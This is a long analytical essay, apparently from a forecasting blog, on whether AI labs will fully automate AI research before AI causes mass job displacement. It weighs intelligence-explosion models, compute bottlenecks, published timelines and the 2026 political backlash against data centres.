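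AI has probably put far fewer people out of work than this. The calculation assumes that the gap is as large nationally as in ADP's records, that AI caused all of it, and that nobody affected found another job. But growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent.

Mass displacement would require about five million people to be out of work at once. In the year to June 2026, the gap grew by about four points, or around 370,000 jobs on the same generous assumptions. At that pace, it would take another nine years to reach five million. AI is improving too quickly for this to be a forecast. For mass displacement to come sooner, employers would have to reduce their hiring of beginners much faster than they have so far, or AI would have to start displacing experienced workers, who show no comparable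 gap yet.

The first of these could happen without any layoffs. If 15 percent of 50 million office workers left their jobs each year and employers replaced only half of them, the number of office jobs would fall by about 3.75 million a year. That would be enough for mass displacement within a year and a half if the people who would have filled those jobs found no other work. So far, workers in France and the United States have been leaving their jobs less often, which has slowed any such decline.

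### Whether people would notice slower hiring

Job losses are harder to see when employers don't replace workers who retire than when they lay people off. There is no dated event at a named company to report, and the graduates who would have been hired never learn that the jobs existed.

Slow hiring is also hard to see in official statistics. A graduate who takes a restaurant job or goes back to college isn't counted as unemployed. One who keeps looking for work is counted, but usually can't claim unemployment insurance without having worked before, so claims don't rise. Researchers found the gap in the United States only by using monthly records on millions of workers, sorted by age and occupation, and economists still disagree about its cause.

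People can worry about AI without good statistics. In a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor, 62 percent of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, even though the available studies couldn't determine its overall effect on employment. Students and their parents notice when dozens of applications go unanswered, and many will blame AI whether or not it is responsible. But *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a report concluding that AI isn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. A government that wanted to play down the problem could cite such findings and a national unemployment rate that had barely moved, but that would be much harder after a year of large layoffs among experienced workers.

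## How soon mass job loss would follow automated research

If an AI company fully automated its research within the next few years, mass job losses would probably not have happened yet. They could follow within a year or two if automated researchers quickly built AI that could do most office work and employers hurried to use it. They could also take decades if AI progress soon slowed again or employers needed as long to reorganize as factory owners did with electricity.

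### What makes the loop speed up

Suppose AI has taken over a lab's research and finds a way to get twice as much work out of each chip. The lab can then run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips to look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so the next doubling takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of automated researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling takes.

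More exactly, each doubling of total research effort to date has to more than double software efficiency. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, roughly the pace of recent years, and the lab gets no new chips.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 20 months |
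| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

Five doublings make AI 32 times as efficient. They take less than two years in the top row, where the pace is still rising at that point, and almost five years in the bottom row, where the feedback loop is weakening.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Aschenbrenner's rough figures, a 100-fold gain in efficiency for a tenfold increase in research effort, imply that efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles. Erdil and Barnett, using earlier Epoch AI estimates for several kinds of software, thought the loop was about as likely as not to speed up if research effort were all that mattered.

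In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year once AI had fully automated AI research. They give only about a 20 percent chance to more than ten years of progress in under a year.

The feedback loop could also begin before AI research is fully automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI helps a lab. It gets more research out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters a lot because the remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go, and halving their share could double the maximum speed they allow.

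*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that hard tasks of this kind need not stop an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough. It concludes that productivity gains so far are too small to start one, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### The shortage of chips

All of this assumes that researchers need only time to think. Writing for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett object that researchers also need data from experiments, which take computing power. Among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each by a factor of three to four a year. They see this as evidence that experiments matter, but not of how much they do.

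Economists often describe this sort of trade-off with the formula

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

Here Y is the pace of research, C is computing power, L is research labor, a is the weight given to computing power, and s is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. C and L both start at 1, so Y does too. If C then stays fixed while L grows, and s is below 1, r is negative, so L^r shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a^(1/r). With s at 0.7 and a at 0.5, r is about −0.43 and the limit is 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. Even an unlimited number of automated researchers would therefore make research only about five times as fast.

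| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to s, differing by a factor of 100 between s = 0.7 and s = 0.9. The same change in s would make a noticeable but much smaller difference to a lab with 100 times the labor.

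Erdil and Barnett took the value of 0.7 from a 2014 study of labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they argue, a loop driven by software alone would die out before AI became ten times as efficient. They admit they know of no good estimate for AI research and can't rule out a value of 1 or more. Still, they think an explosion from software alone is unlikely unless someone finds better evidence for it.

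Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies to this argument. One weakness of the argument is its comparison with factories. A factory can't do much with ten workers per machine, but a lab with too many researchers and too few chips can change what it studies. Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects labs to move to research that takes more thinking and fewer experiments.

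Critics have also applied the formula to a hypothetical lab with today's researchers, but whose only computing power is one person with an abacus. The formula implies that unlimited chips would make this lab's research only about five times as fast, which is absurd. So it can't hold over such enormous changes, though it could still be roughly right for the first tenfold increase in labor.

Past growth in research inputs is also hard to reconcile with a low elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor. Between 2012 and 2025, computing power for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold, while research labor at the leading labs grew perhaps several thousandfold. If the two were poor substitutes, researchers should by now be the scarce input, and automating them would help a great deal.

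The best answer to this is that the experiments grew too. If a lab's computing power and its largest training run both grow 100-fold, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, gives the first estimate of s from data on AI companies. In its basic version, computing power and labor are strong substitutes, so chips need not hold back the loop. But when the estimate allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, s is close to zero, and more labor achieves little without more chips.

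Both versions use the same limited data, so the estimate doesn't settle much. It would help to know how often a result from a small experiment holds at full scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on computing power mixed for this reason.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a lab could run short of computing power for its automated researchers or for training the next model, as well as for experiments. A shortage of data could also hold the lab back, though some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

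METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, counts against an elasticity near zero. At that value, extra labor would hardly have helped unless Anthropic had been short of researchers rather than chips. But the estimate fits an elasticity of 0.7 reasonably well. If better algorithms and more computing power contribute equally to progress, as Cotra assumed, making algorithmic research five times as fast would make overall progress three times as fast. A lab could reach Erdil and Barnett's ceiling and still make six years of progress in two, as long as its supply of chips kept growing as before. A shortage of chips might therefore prevent an explosion but still allow a speedup large enough to matter for jobs.

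### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model of this process, which accounts for the shortage of chips. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The second ends when AI has research taste as good as the best human researcher's and can do AI research without people. The forecasters call this a superhuman AI researcher. In the third stage, AI becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and then reaches superintelligence.

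The length of the second stage depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when it masters coding. By the third stage, faster coding adds very little because the lab has too few chips to run more experiments. Better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment, and the fastest simulated intelligence explosions come from taste alone. Others stall until the lab gets more chips.

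In its latest forecasts, dated August 16, 2026, the AI Futures Project gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. It assumes that the uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Its earlier forecasts mainly extrapolated METR's time horizon, although nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

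Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of about 20 for an Automated Coder. The part due to AI then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Different starting points give these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in METR's trial | Spring 2029 |
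| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | Autumn 2027 |

The date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Even if Anthropic's staff greatly exaggerate how much AI helps them, the date moves by only about a year and a half. With a doubling time of ten months, Kokotajlo's date would slip to early 2030.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's update, a reader questioned whether uplift, the speedup engineers get from AI, shows how close AI is to doing all coding, because engineers who work 20 times as fast with AI may still be indispensable. The reply was that uplift is a fair sign because AI is taking over coding gradually. That seems reasonable for coding, but OpenAI's agents still often need a person to step in, and it could take a long time to eliminate the last few kinds of help they need.

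Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, give similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. It also found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. The methods aren't fully independent, though, since the same forecasters chose the inputs for all of them.

In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. The dates in the August forecasts were slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. With Halstead's settings, the model had given 70 percent and almost 90 percent for those dates, which Halstead thought was too confident.

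The forecasters expect the later stages to go quickly, though how quickly depends mostly on how fast AI's taste improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes about a year. With Lifland's lower estimate of how fast taste improves, it takes 1.75 years, according to Lifland's comments for the AI Futures Project. In August the project began accounting for the time needed to train a new model before a lab can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest cases less likely. Lifland also raised the estimate for taste somewhat after seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research.

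According to figures a reader quoted from the AI Futures Project's forecast page, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is December 2028, and the median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work is November 2028. If these dates are right, AI would become able to do nearly all office work at about the same time as it took over AI research. The gap between automated research and mass job losses would then be almost entirely the time employers took to adopt the AI.

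The one-month difference isn't meaningful, because the model converts research ability into general ability very roughly. The forecast dates also move a lot. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in a single quarter. That shift is about as long as the model's predicted time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

### How faster research would reach jobs

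A discovery in an AI lab doesn't displace workers until employers use a model that includes it. The lab may have to train a new model, test it and decide to sell it, which could take months. Employers would then take time to adopt the model, and mass job loss would follow only if the displaced workers couldn't find other jobs.

Office work would be automated first because automating it requires only software and chips. Automated researchers would have to fix the weaknesses that tests of office work reveal, such as poor judgment and trouble with unfamiliar programs. If this would take another six years at the old pace of progress, it would take two years at three times that pace and less than one in Davidson and Houlden's most extreme case.

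Faster research would bring mass job losses forward only so far, because employers would still need time to adopt the AI. Suppose they needed five years to start using the finished AI widely. Mass job losses would then come about seven years after automated research if the AI took two years to finish, and less than six years after if it took under a year. Beyond a certain point, faster research hardly shortens the gap unless it also makes AI easier to adopt. It might help employers whose old software is the obstacle, but it wouldn't remove legal barriers.

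If some employers moved quickly, though, mass displacement could start before AI was able to do every office job, since about five million displaced workers would be enough.

AI companies could displace millions of workers without becoming impossibly large. Five million office workers earning $80,000 a year are paid $400 billion in total. If AI companies did that work for a quarter of that amount, their revenue from it would be $100 billion a year. The AI Futures Project put frontier AI company revenue at about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, it would pass $100 billion in early 2027. Revenue on that scale wouldn't prove that AI had displaced anyone, because companies also pay for AI to help the workers they keep.

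A shortage of chips could lengthen the gap between automated research and mass job loss by slowing progress towards AI that can do other jobs, but it could also shorten the gap by giving labs a reason to sell the AI they already have. Erdil and Barnett argue that once researchers ran out of experiments, a lab would need many more chips, and that AI could speed up chip production only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably well beyond. In that case, AI would have to spread through the economy before any explosion in AI progress.

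Physical work would take longer to automate because someone has to build the robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that faster technological progress will lead to an "industrial explosion", a rapid and lasting increase in industry's growth rate. It allows for a delay of a few years between extra research and the resulting technology. Clark also expects bottlenecks in the economy wherever fast digital work depends on slow physical processes, such as drug trials.

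Some invented numbers illustrate the possible delay. Suppose factories build 100,000 robots in the first year, each able to do one person's job, and double their output every year. They would reach a total of five million robots during the sixth year, or during the fourth if output quadrupled every year. Designing the robots and building the first factories would add to the delay.

This delay probably matters more for technological unemployment than for mass displacement, which office layoffs alone could cause. Physical jobs could even employ some of the laid-off workers for a while, particularly if companies were building factories and data centers as fast as they could, but few bookkeepers can retrain as electricians within a few months.

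### Forecasts with dates

In 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Clark did not expect this to happen in 2026, but thought AI might train a successor to a smaller, less advanced model within a year or two.

Clark relies on public evidence, much of it from tests of AI research skills. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21 percent in September 2024 to more than 95 percent in December 2025. AI did less well at improving small language models through further training, where the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions that human researchers had trained. Clark therefore bases the forecast partly on the trend continuing and partly on the argument that most AI research requires little inspiration.

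Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also gives a probability of slightly under 30 percent by the end of 2028. The author had almost doubled their previous estimate, but warned that these guesses weren't very stable. So two well-informed people differed by at least 30 percentage points on the same event, a little over two years before the deadline.

Forecasts for work in general are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. They forecast when an AI system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance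 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039.

These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. If that is included, the experts' estimate of the probability reached 50 percent later, perhaps in the late 2050s.

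They are also not forecasts of mass displacement, which could come much earlier than the panel's milestone because it requires AI to take over only a few large occupations. It could also come later, because AI that costs four times as much as a worker would meet the milestone's definition but replace hardly anyone. AI research is itself a mainly non-physical occupation, so by definition AI would have to be very good at most of it before the milestone is reached.

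The panel may also be too cautious. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The score represents only five of 15 problems, but the institute had found similar underestimates on three other tests. Experts who underestimate AI's progress on tests could still be right about occupations, which involve much more than a test can measure.

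*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about AI and the labor market. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in the share of Americans working or looking for work, about as large as population changes alone would cause. In a scenario where AI quickly overtakes people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected much larger economic effects.

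If Clark's forecast and these answers are both right, AI research would be automated more than a year before mass job losses. But most respondents probably don't share Clark's forecast.

Older surveys show that such dates can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI that outdoes people at all work was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. That 69-year difference is larger than most predicted gaps between automated research and mass job losses. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability.

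| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI can build its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work | Median of November 2028 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
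| AI experts, 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI outdoes people at all work | Median of 2047 or 2116 |

The gap of about 20 years between Clark's date and the panel's mostly reflects disagreement between forecasters, so it is a poor estimate of how long mass job losses would take to follow automated research. Someone who expects AI to build its successor by 2028 is unlikely to expect it to need until 2050 to match an accountant. Kokotajlo, who gives dates for both kinds of ability, puts them a month apart. Few people have given dates for mass displacement itself. Amodei, who has, expects both mass displacement and automated research soon.

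### Why two medians don't settle the order

Even if one person gave a median date for each event, the earlier median wouldn't show how likely that event was to come first. In an invented example, a forecaster's median is 2029 for full automation of AI research and 2032 for mass displacement. Both forecasts follow bell curves, and their standard deviations, which measure the forecaster's uncertainty, are 3 and 4 years.

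The median gap is three years. If the two dates are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is √(3² + 4²) = 5 years. The forecaster would then give a 73 percent chance that research is automated first and a 27 percent chance of the opposite order.

But the dates are probably not independent. Both events are likely to come early if AI improves faster than expected, and late if investors stop paying for new data centers. If the correlation between the dates is 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap falls to √(3² + 4² − 2 × 0.8 × 3 × 4), or about 2.4 years. The chance that research is automated first then rises to 89 percent, although neither median has changed.

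| Correlation between the dates | Research automated first | Research first by at least two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 66% |

The last column changes less. Even at a correlation of 0.8, mass displacement has about a one-in-three chance of coming before automated research or within two years after it.

Real forecasts skew toward late dates. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance of it coming before mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of it coming after 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. Because very late dates get so much weight, whether mass job losses are likely to come first depends heavily on what the forecaster thinks would happen to jobs if AI research stayed hard to automate for decades. In that case, AI that was good at routine office work but poor at research would have plenty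 of time to displace people before research was automated.

Politics could also weaken or even reverse the correlation. If early layoffs led a government to restrict AI research, mass displacement would come early and automated research would come late.

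## How much job loss a political reaction takes

Opposition to AI grew quickly in the United States in 2026, although few people there had lost their jobs to it. So a political reaction can come before mass job losses. But most of the opposition that had any effect targeted data centers, which people opposed for many reasons besides jobs. Earlier episodes suggest that job losses can take a decade or more to change policy, and that some never do.

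### What earlier job losses did to politics

The best-studied recent example is import competition from China, which increased rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and other economists estimated in 2016 that it had eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is about 1.5 percent of the labor force over twelve years, and less than half of the five million people that mass displacement would put out of work at once.

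Even so, it changed how people voted. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared parts of the country that faced more and less Chinese competition, in elections from 2000 to 2016. They isolated the part of import growth that came from changes in China, so that local troubles with other causes wouldn't distort the results. In presidential elections, the more exposed counties shifted toward the Republican candidate. In congressional elections, exposed districts that had a white majority or were already Republican became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those that had a nonwhite majority or were already Democratic became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both groups of districts. Autor and colleagues call their evidence of this realignment "strong though not definitive."

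The realignment began before 2016, but the United States didn't put broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, about 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Most of the job losses had already happened by then. If job losses from AI took that long to change policy, they wouldn't affect whether AI companies automated their research in the next few years. The same shock pushed different districts in opposite political directions, so voters can be angry about lost jobs without agreeing on what to do.

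Some automation has caused very little political reaction. In the 1920s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers directly. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that when a city switched over, the number of young women working there as operators fell by more than half. Existing operators often ended up in worse-paid work or stopped working, but later groups of young women found other jobs, many of them in offices and restaurants. The change never became a major national issue, probably in part because it happened one city at a time and mostly affected people who had not yet started work.

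AI's effect so far looks more like the operators' case than the factory workers', because employers have mainly been hiring fewer beginners. It is also less concentrated than factory closures, which can ruin a whole town. But AI threatens office workers across the country, a group that trade mostly did not hurt. Many of them are college graduates, who vote at higher rates than other people.

A recession could also hide AI's part in job losses. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that, according to Goldman Sachs economists, routine jobs declined sharply in past recessions and did not recover. Someone who loses a job in a recession may well blame the president or the banks. The same economists expect AI displacement to have a larger effect only after 2027. If they are right, a political reaction that depends on actual losses might not start until 2028.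 Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of that year.

### Fear without much job loss

Most Americans think AI could eliminate many jobs, but far fewer worry about their own. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities in both parties and at all ages and income levels (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). By comparison, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

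In a Gallup survey, 27 percent of U.S. workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year and the highest figure Gallup has recorded (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

Worry has grown especially quickly among young people. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61 percent in 2024 (Cross, 2026, *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*). That brought them roughly level with people aged 30 to 64. For the first time, a majority of them were also more concerned than excited about AI.

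This fits the evidence that young people are having trouble getting hired, but few workers of any age say they have lost a job to AI. In a survey of 1,250 employed adults, about 3 percent said they had, while 6 percent had found a job that AI created and 9 percent had received a promotion linked to AI, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The survey included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

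Much of the fear must therefore come from what people hear. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, who argues that AI executives' warnings about job losses have made the public more anxious. Politicians have repeated these warnings. Senator Josh Hawley cited a projection of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years, the same range as Amodei's, when promoting a bill on AI layoffs. A forecast can evidently start a political reaction before any of the losses happen. It could also discredit later warnings if the losses don't come.

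### The 2026 midterm elections

Hardly anyone chose a candidate mainly because of AI. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 percent. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

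However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. The two results are compatible because people can name only one top issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might also name the economy as the top issue, so the 1 percent figure probably understates how much AI mattered.

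Voters opposed data centers much more clearly when they could decide on them directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions, whereas the reaction to Chinese imports drove the parties apart.

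Besides jobs, people objected to higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. In Buchanan's focus groups, some described data centers as soulless buildings where "nobody actually works," and some seem to have feared more surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, found that voters felt the world was changing faster and that they had less and less control over it. They weren't angry about anything specific that AI had done.

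Data centers may attract this anger partly because they are the part of AI that local voters can influence. A company needs permission to build one, but not to let an AI run experiments. Many of these objections would remain even if nobody lost a job to AI, so the opposition could keep growing while unemployment stayed low.

The effect on the parties is harder to judge. A poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But Climate Power has an interest in that result, and CBS News (2026) found that economic issues had hurt the president's party. Democrats won control of Congress, but this evidence doesn't justify giving AI much of the credit.

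### Unions, protests and bills

In *AI 2027*, ten thousand people march against AI in Washington in late 2026. Actual opposition was more local. In October, for example, people demonstrated against data centers at the Pennsylvania Capitol in Harrisburg. Ballot measures probably mattered more to AI companies than a march that size would have, because they could block or delay particular projects.

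Unions have mostly tried to control how employers use AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it for scripts. In 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored several successful bills on AI at work. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praised a Senate bill that would make technology companies pay for training and a stronger safety net (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Younger union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared spending years and going into debt to learn a trade, only for AI to take the work.

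By early December 2026, states had passed laws on reporting layoffs, but the main bills in Congress had not become law:

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Make employers disclose whether AI is a reason for layoffs | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut's AI act | Add AI to layoff notices and tell job applicants when employers use it | In force since October 2026 |
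| California's SB 951 | Make employers give notice when AI causes mass layoffs | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs | Introduced in both houses |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Have the industry fund training and benefits | Introduced in the Senate |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Extend unemployment benefits when unemployment is high | Introduced in the Senate |
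| Federal data center moratorium | Pause construction of data centers | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until there are safeguards | Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it in 2027 |

The reporting laws may not reveal much. No employer cited AI in a layoff notice in the year after New York added an AI checkbox to its form, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Yet Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 142,000 announced job cuts attributed to AI across the country between January and November 2026, and some of these were very likely in New York. Employers seem willing to attribute job cuts to AI when they talk to investors but not when they fill in a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will be of little use without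 clear guidance on what counts as a layoff caused by AI.

Extended benefits would also arrive late. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would let people receive benefits for 52 weeks, up from the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The rate was about 4.4 percent at the end of 2025, so seven million more people would have to be out of work before the extension began, and the bill doesn't try to prevent those job losses.

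### Which demands would slow AI research

Retraining, income support and layoff reporting would barely affect AI research. A tax on AI companies to pay for them might reduce what the companies spend on research, but probably not by much. These measures could even help AI companies, because workers with better protection have less reason to demand a halt to AI development.

A ban on superintelligence or a pause in developing advanced AI would affect research directly, but politicians argue for such limits mainly on safety grounds. When Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in early December, he warned about jobs, privacy and democracy, but he considered AI escaping human control the gravest danger (Faisal, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*). *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes his political strategy as centered on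 human survival. If legislators restrict AI research because they fear extinction, it matters less whether job losses come first.

Limits on data centers have advanced further than any other measure that could slow AI research, but they would slow it only indirectly, and a company that one county turns away can try another. Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan expects the opposition to cause longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. But she notes that efforts before the election to slow construction had been temporary or had "struggled to advance," as Cameron reports.

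Suppose a lab's computing power would otherwise triple every year, but national restrictions on construction mean it only doubles. After two years, the lab would have four times its initial computing power instead of nine times, putting it about nine months behind where it would have been without the restrictions.

The lab would then have to decide who goes without chips. If it gave priority to its own research, customers would face higher prices or waiting lists, and employers would replace fewer people with AI. Limits on data centers could therefore delay mass job losses more than they delay the automation of AI research, making it more likely that research is automated first.

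Public distrust could have the same effect by discouraging employers from using AI. In an analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek describe a scenario in which regulation and public skepticism limit adoption and keep the effects on jobs manageable. That would help workers, at least for a while, but like slower deployment, it would give voters less warning.

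### What an early reaction would do for alignment

An early political reaction could lengthen the period in which AI can safely help with alignment. If that period would last a year at the current pace, new rules that halved the pace of AI progress would extend it to two years. A lab that kept the same share of a fixed stock of chips for alignment could then do twice as much alignment work. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two rests on similar reasoning.

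The gain would vanish if the lab also halved the share of its chips used for alignment, which it might do if it feared falling behind. A pause that ended before AI could help much with alignment would delay the period when it could, without lengthening it. Human researchers and governments would still have more time to prepare. But if companies kept buying chips during the pause, progress afterwards could be unusually fast.

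Badly aimed rules could also waste the time. Rules that protected jobs but didn't restrict AI research would give a lab more reason to keep its best models for internal use. Fear of a public backlash might also make labs more secretive about what their models can do, which would make it harder for outside researchers to find problems and for voters to see what was coming. New York's experience suggests that requiring companies to report something doesn't ensure they report it honestly.

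Restrictions might also push research abroad. Transformer similarly argues that if AI becomes able to do all work, a country that limits its use could leave its own workers unable to compete with automated systems elsewhere. The effect on safety depends largely on how far ahead the restricted companies are. If American labs had a nine-month lead, a six-month slowdown would leave them in front, but a two-year slowdown would not, unless their foreign competitors slowed down too. Companies might avoid a ban on American data centers by building them in other countries, but a law against training certain models could apply to American companies wherever their chips were.

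Other countries might also impose limits. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it (Southern 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). This view was more common in rich countries than in middle-income ones. Public worry could make it easier for rich democracies to agree on limits, but it would have less influence on China's government.

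People who care mostly about jobs could also provide votes for safety rules that would otherwise fail. Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them, and he argues against regulating AI one issue at a time. Such an agency would help alignment most if it also examined models that companies use only for their own research.

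Any such law would need either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. President Trump, who will be in office until January 2029, has called warnings about AI a "hoax," according to ABC News, and said in September that AI executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. If Clark's forecast is right, a federal law passed in time would therefore need support from many Republicans. Majorities in both parties fear job losses, and that may be one of the few concerns that could win Republican support.
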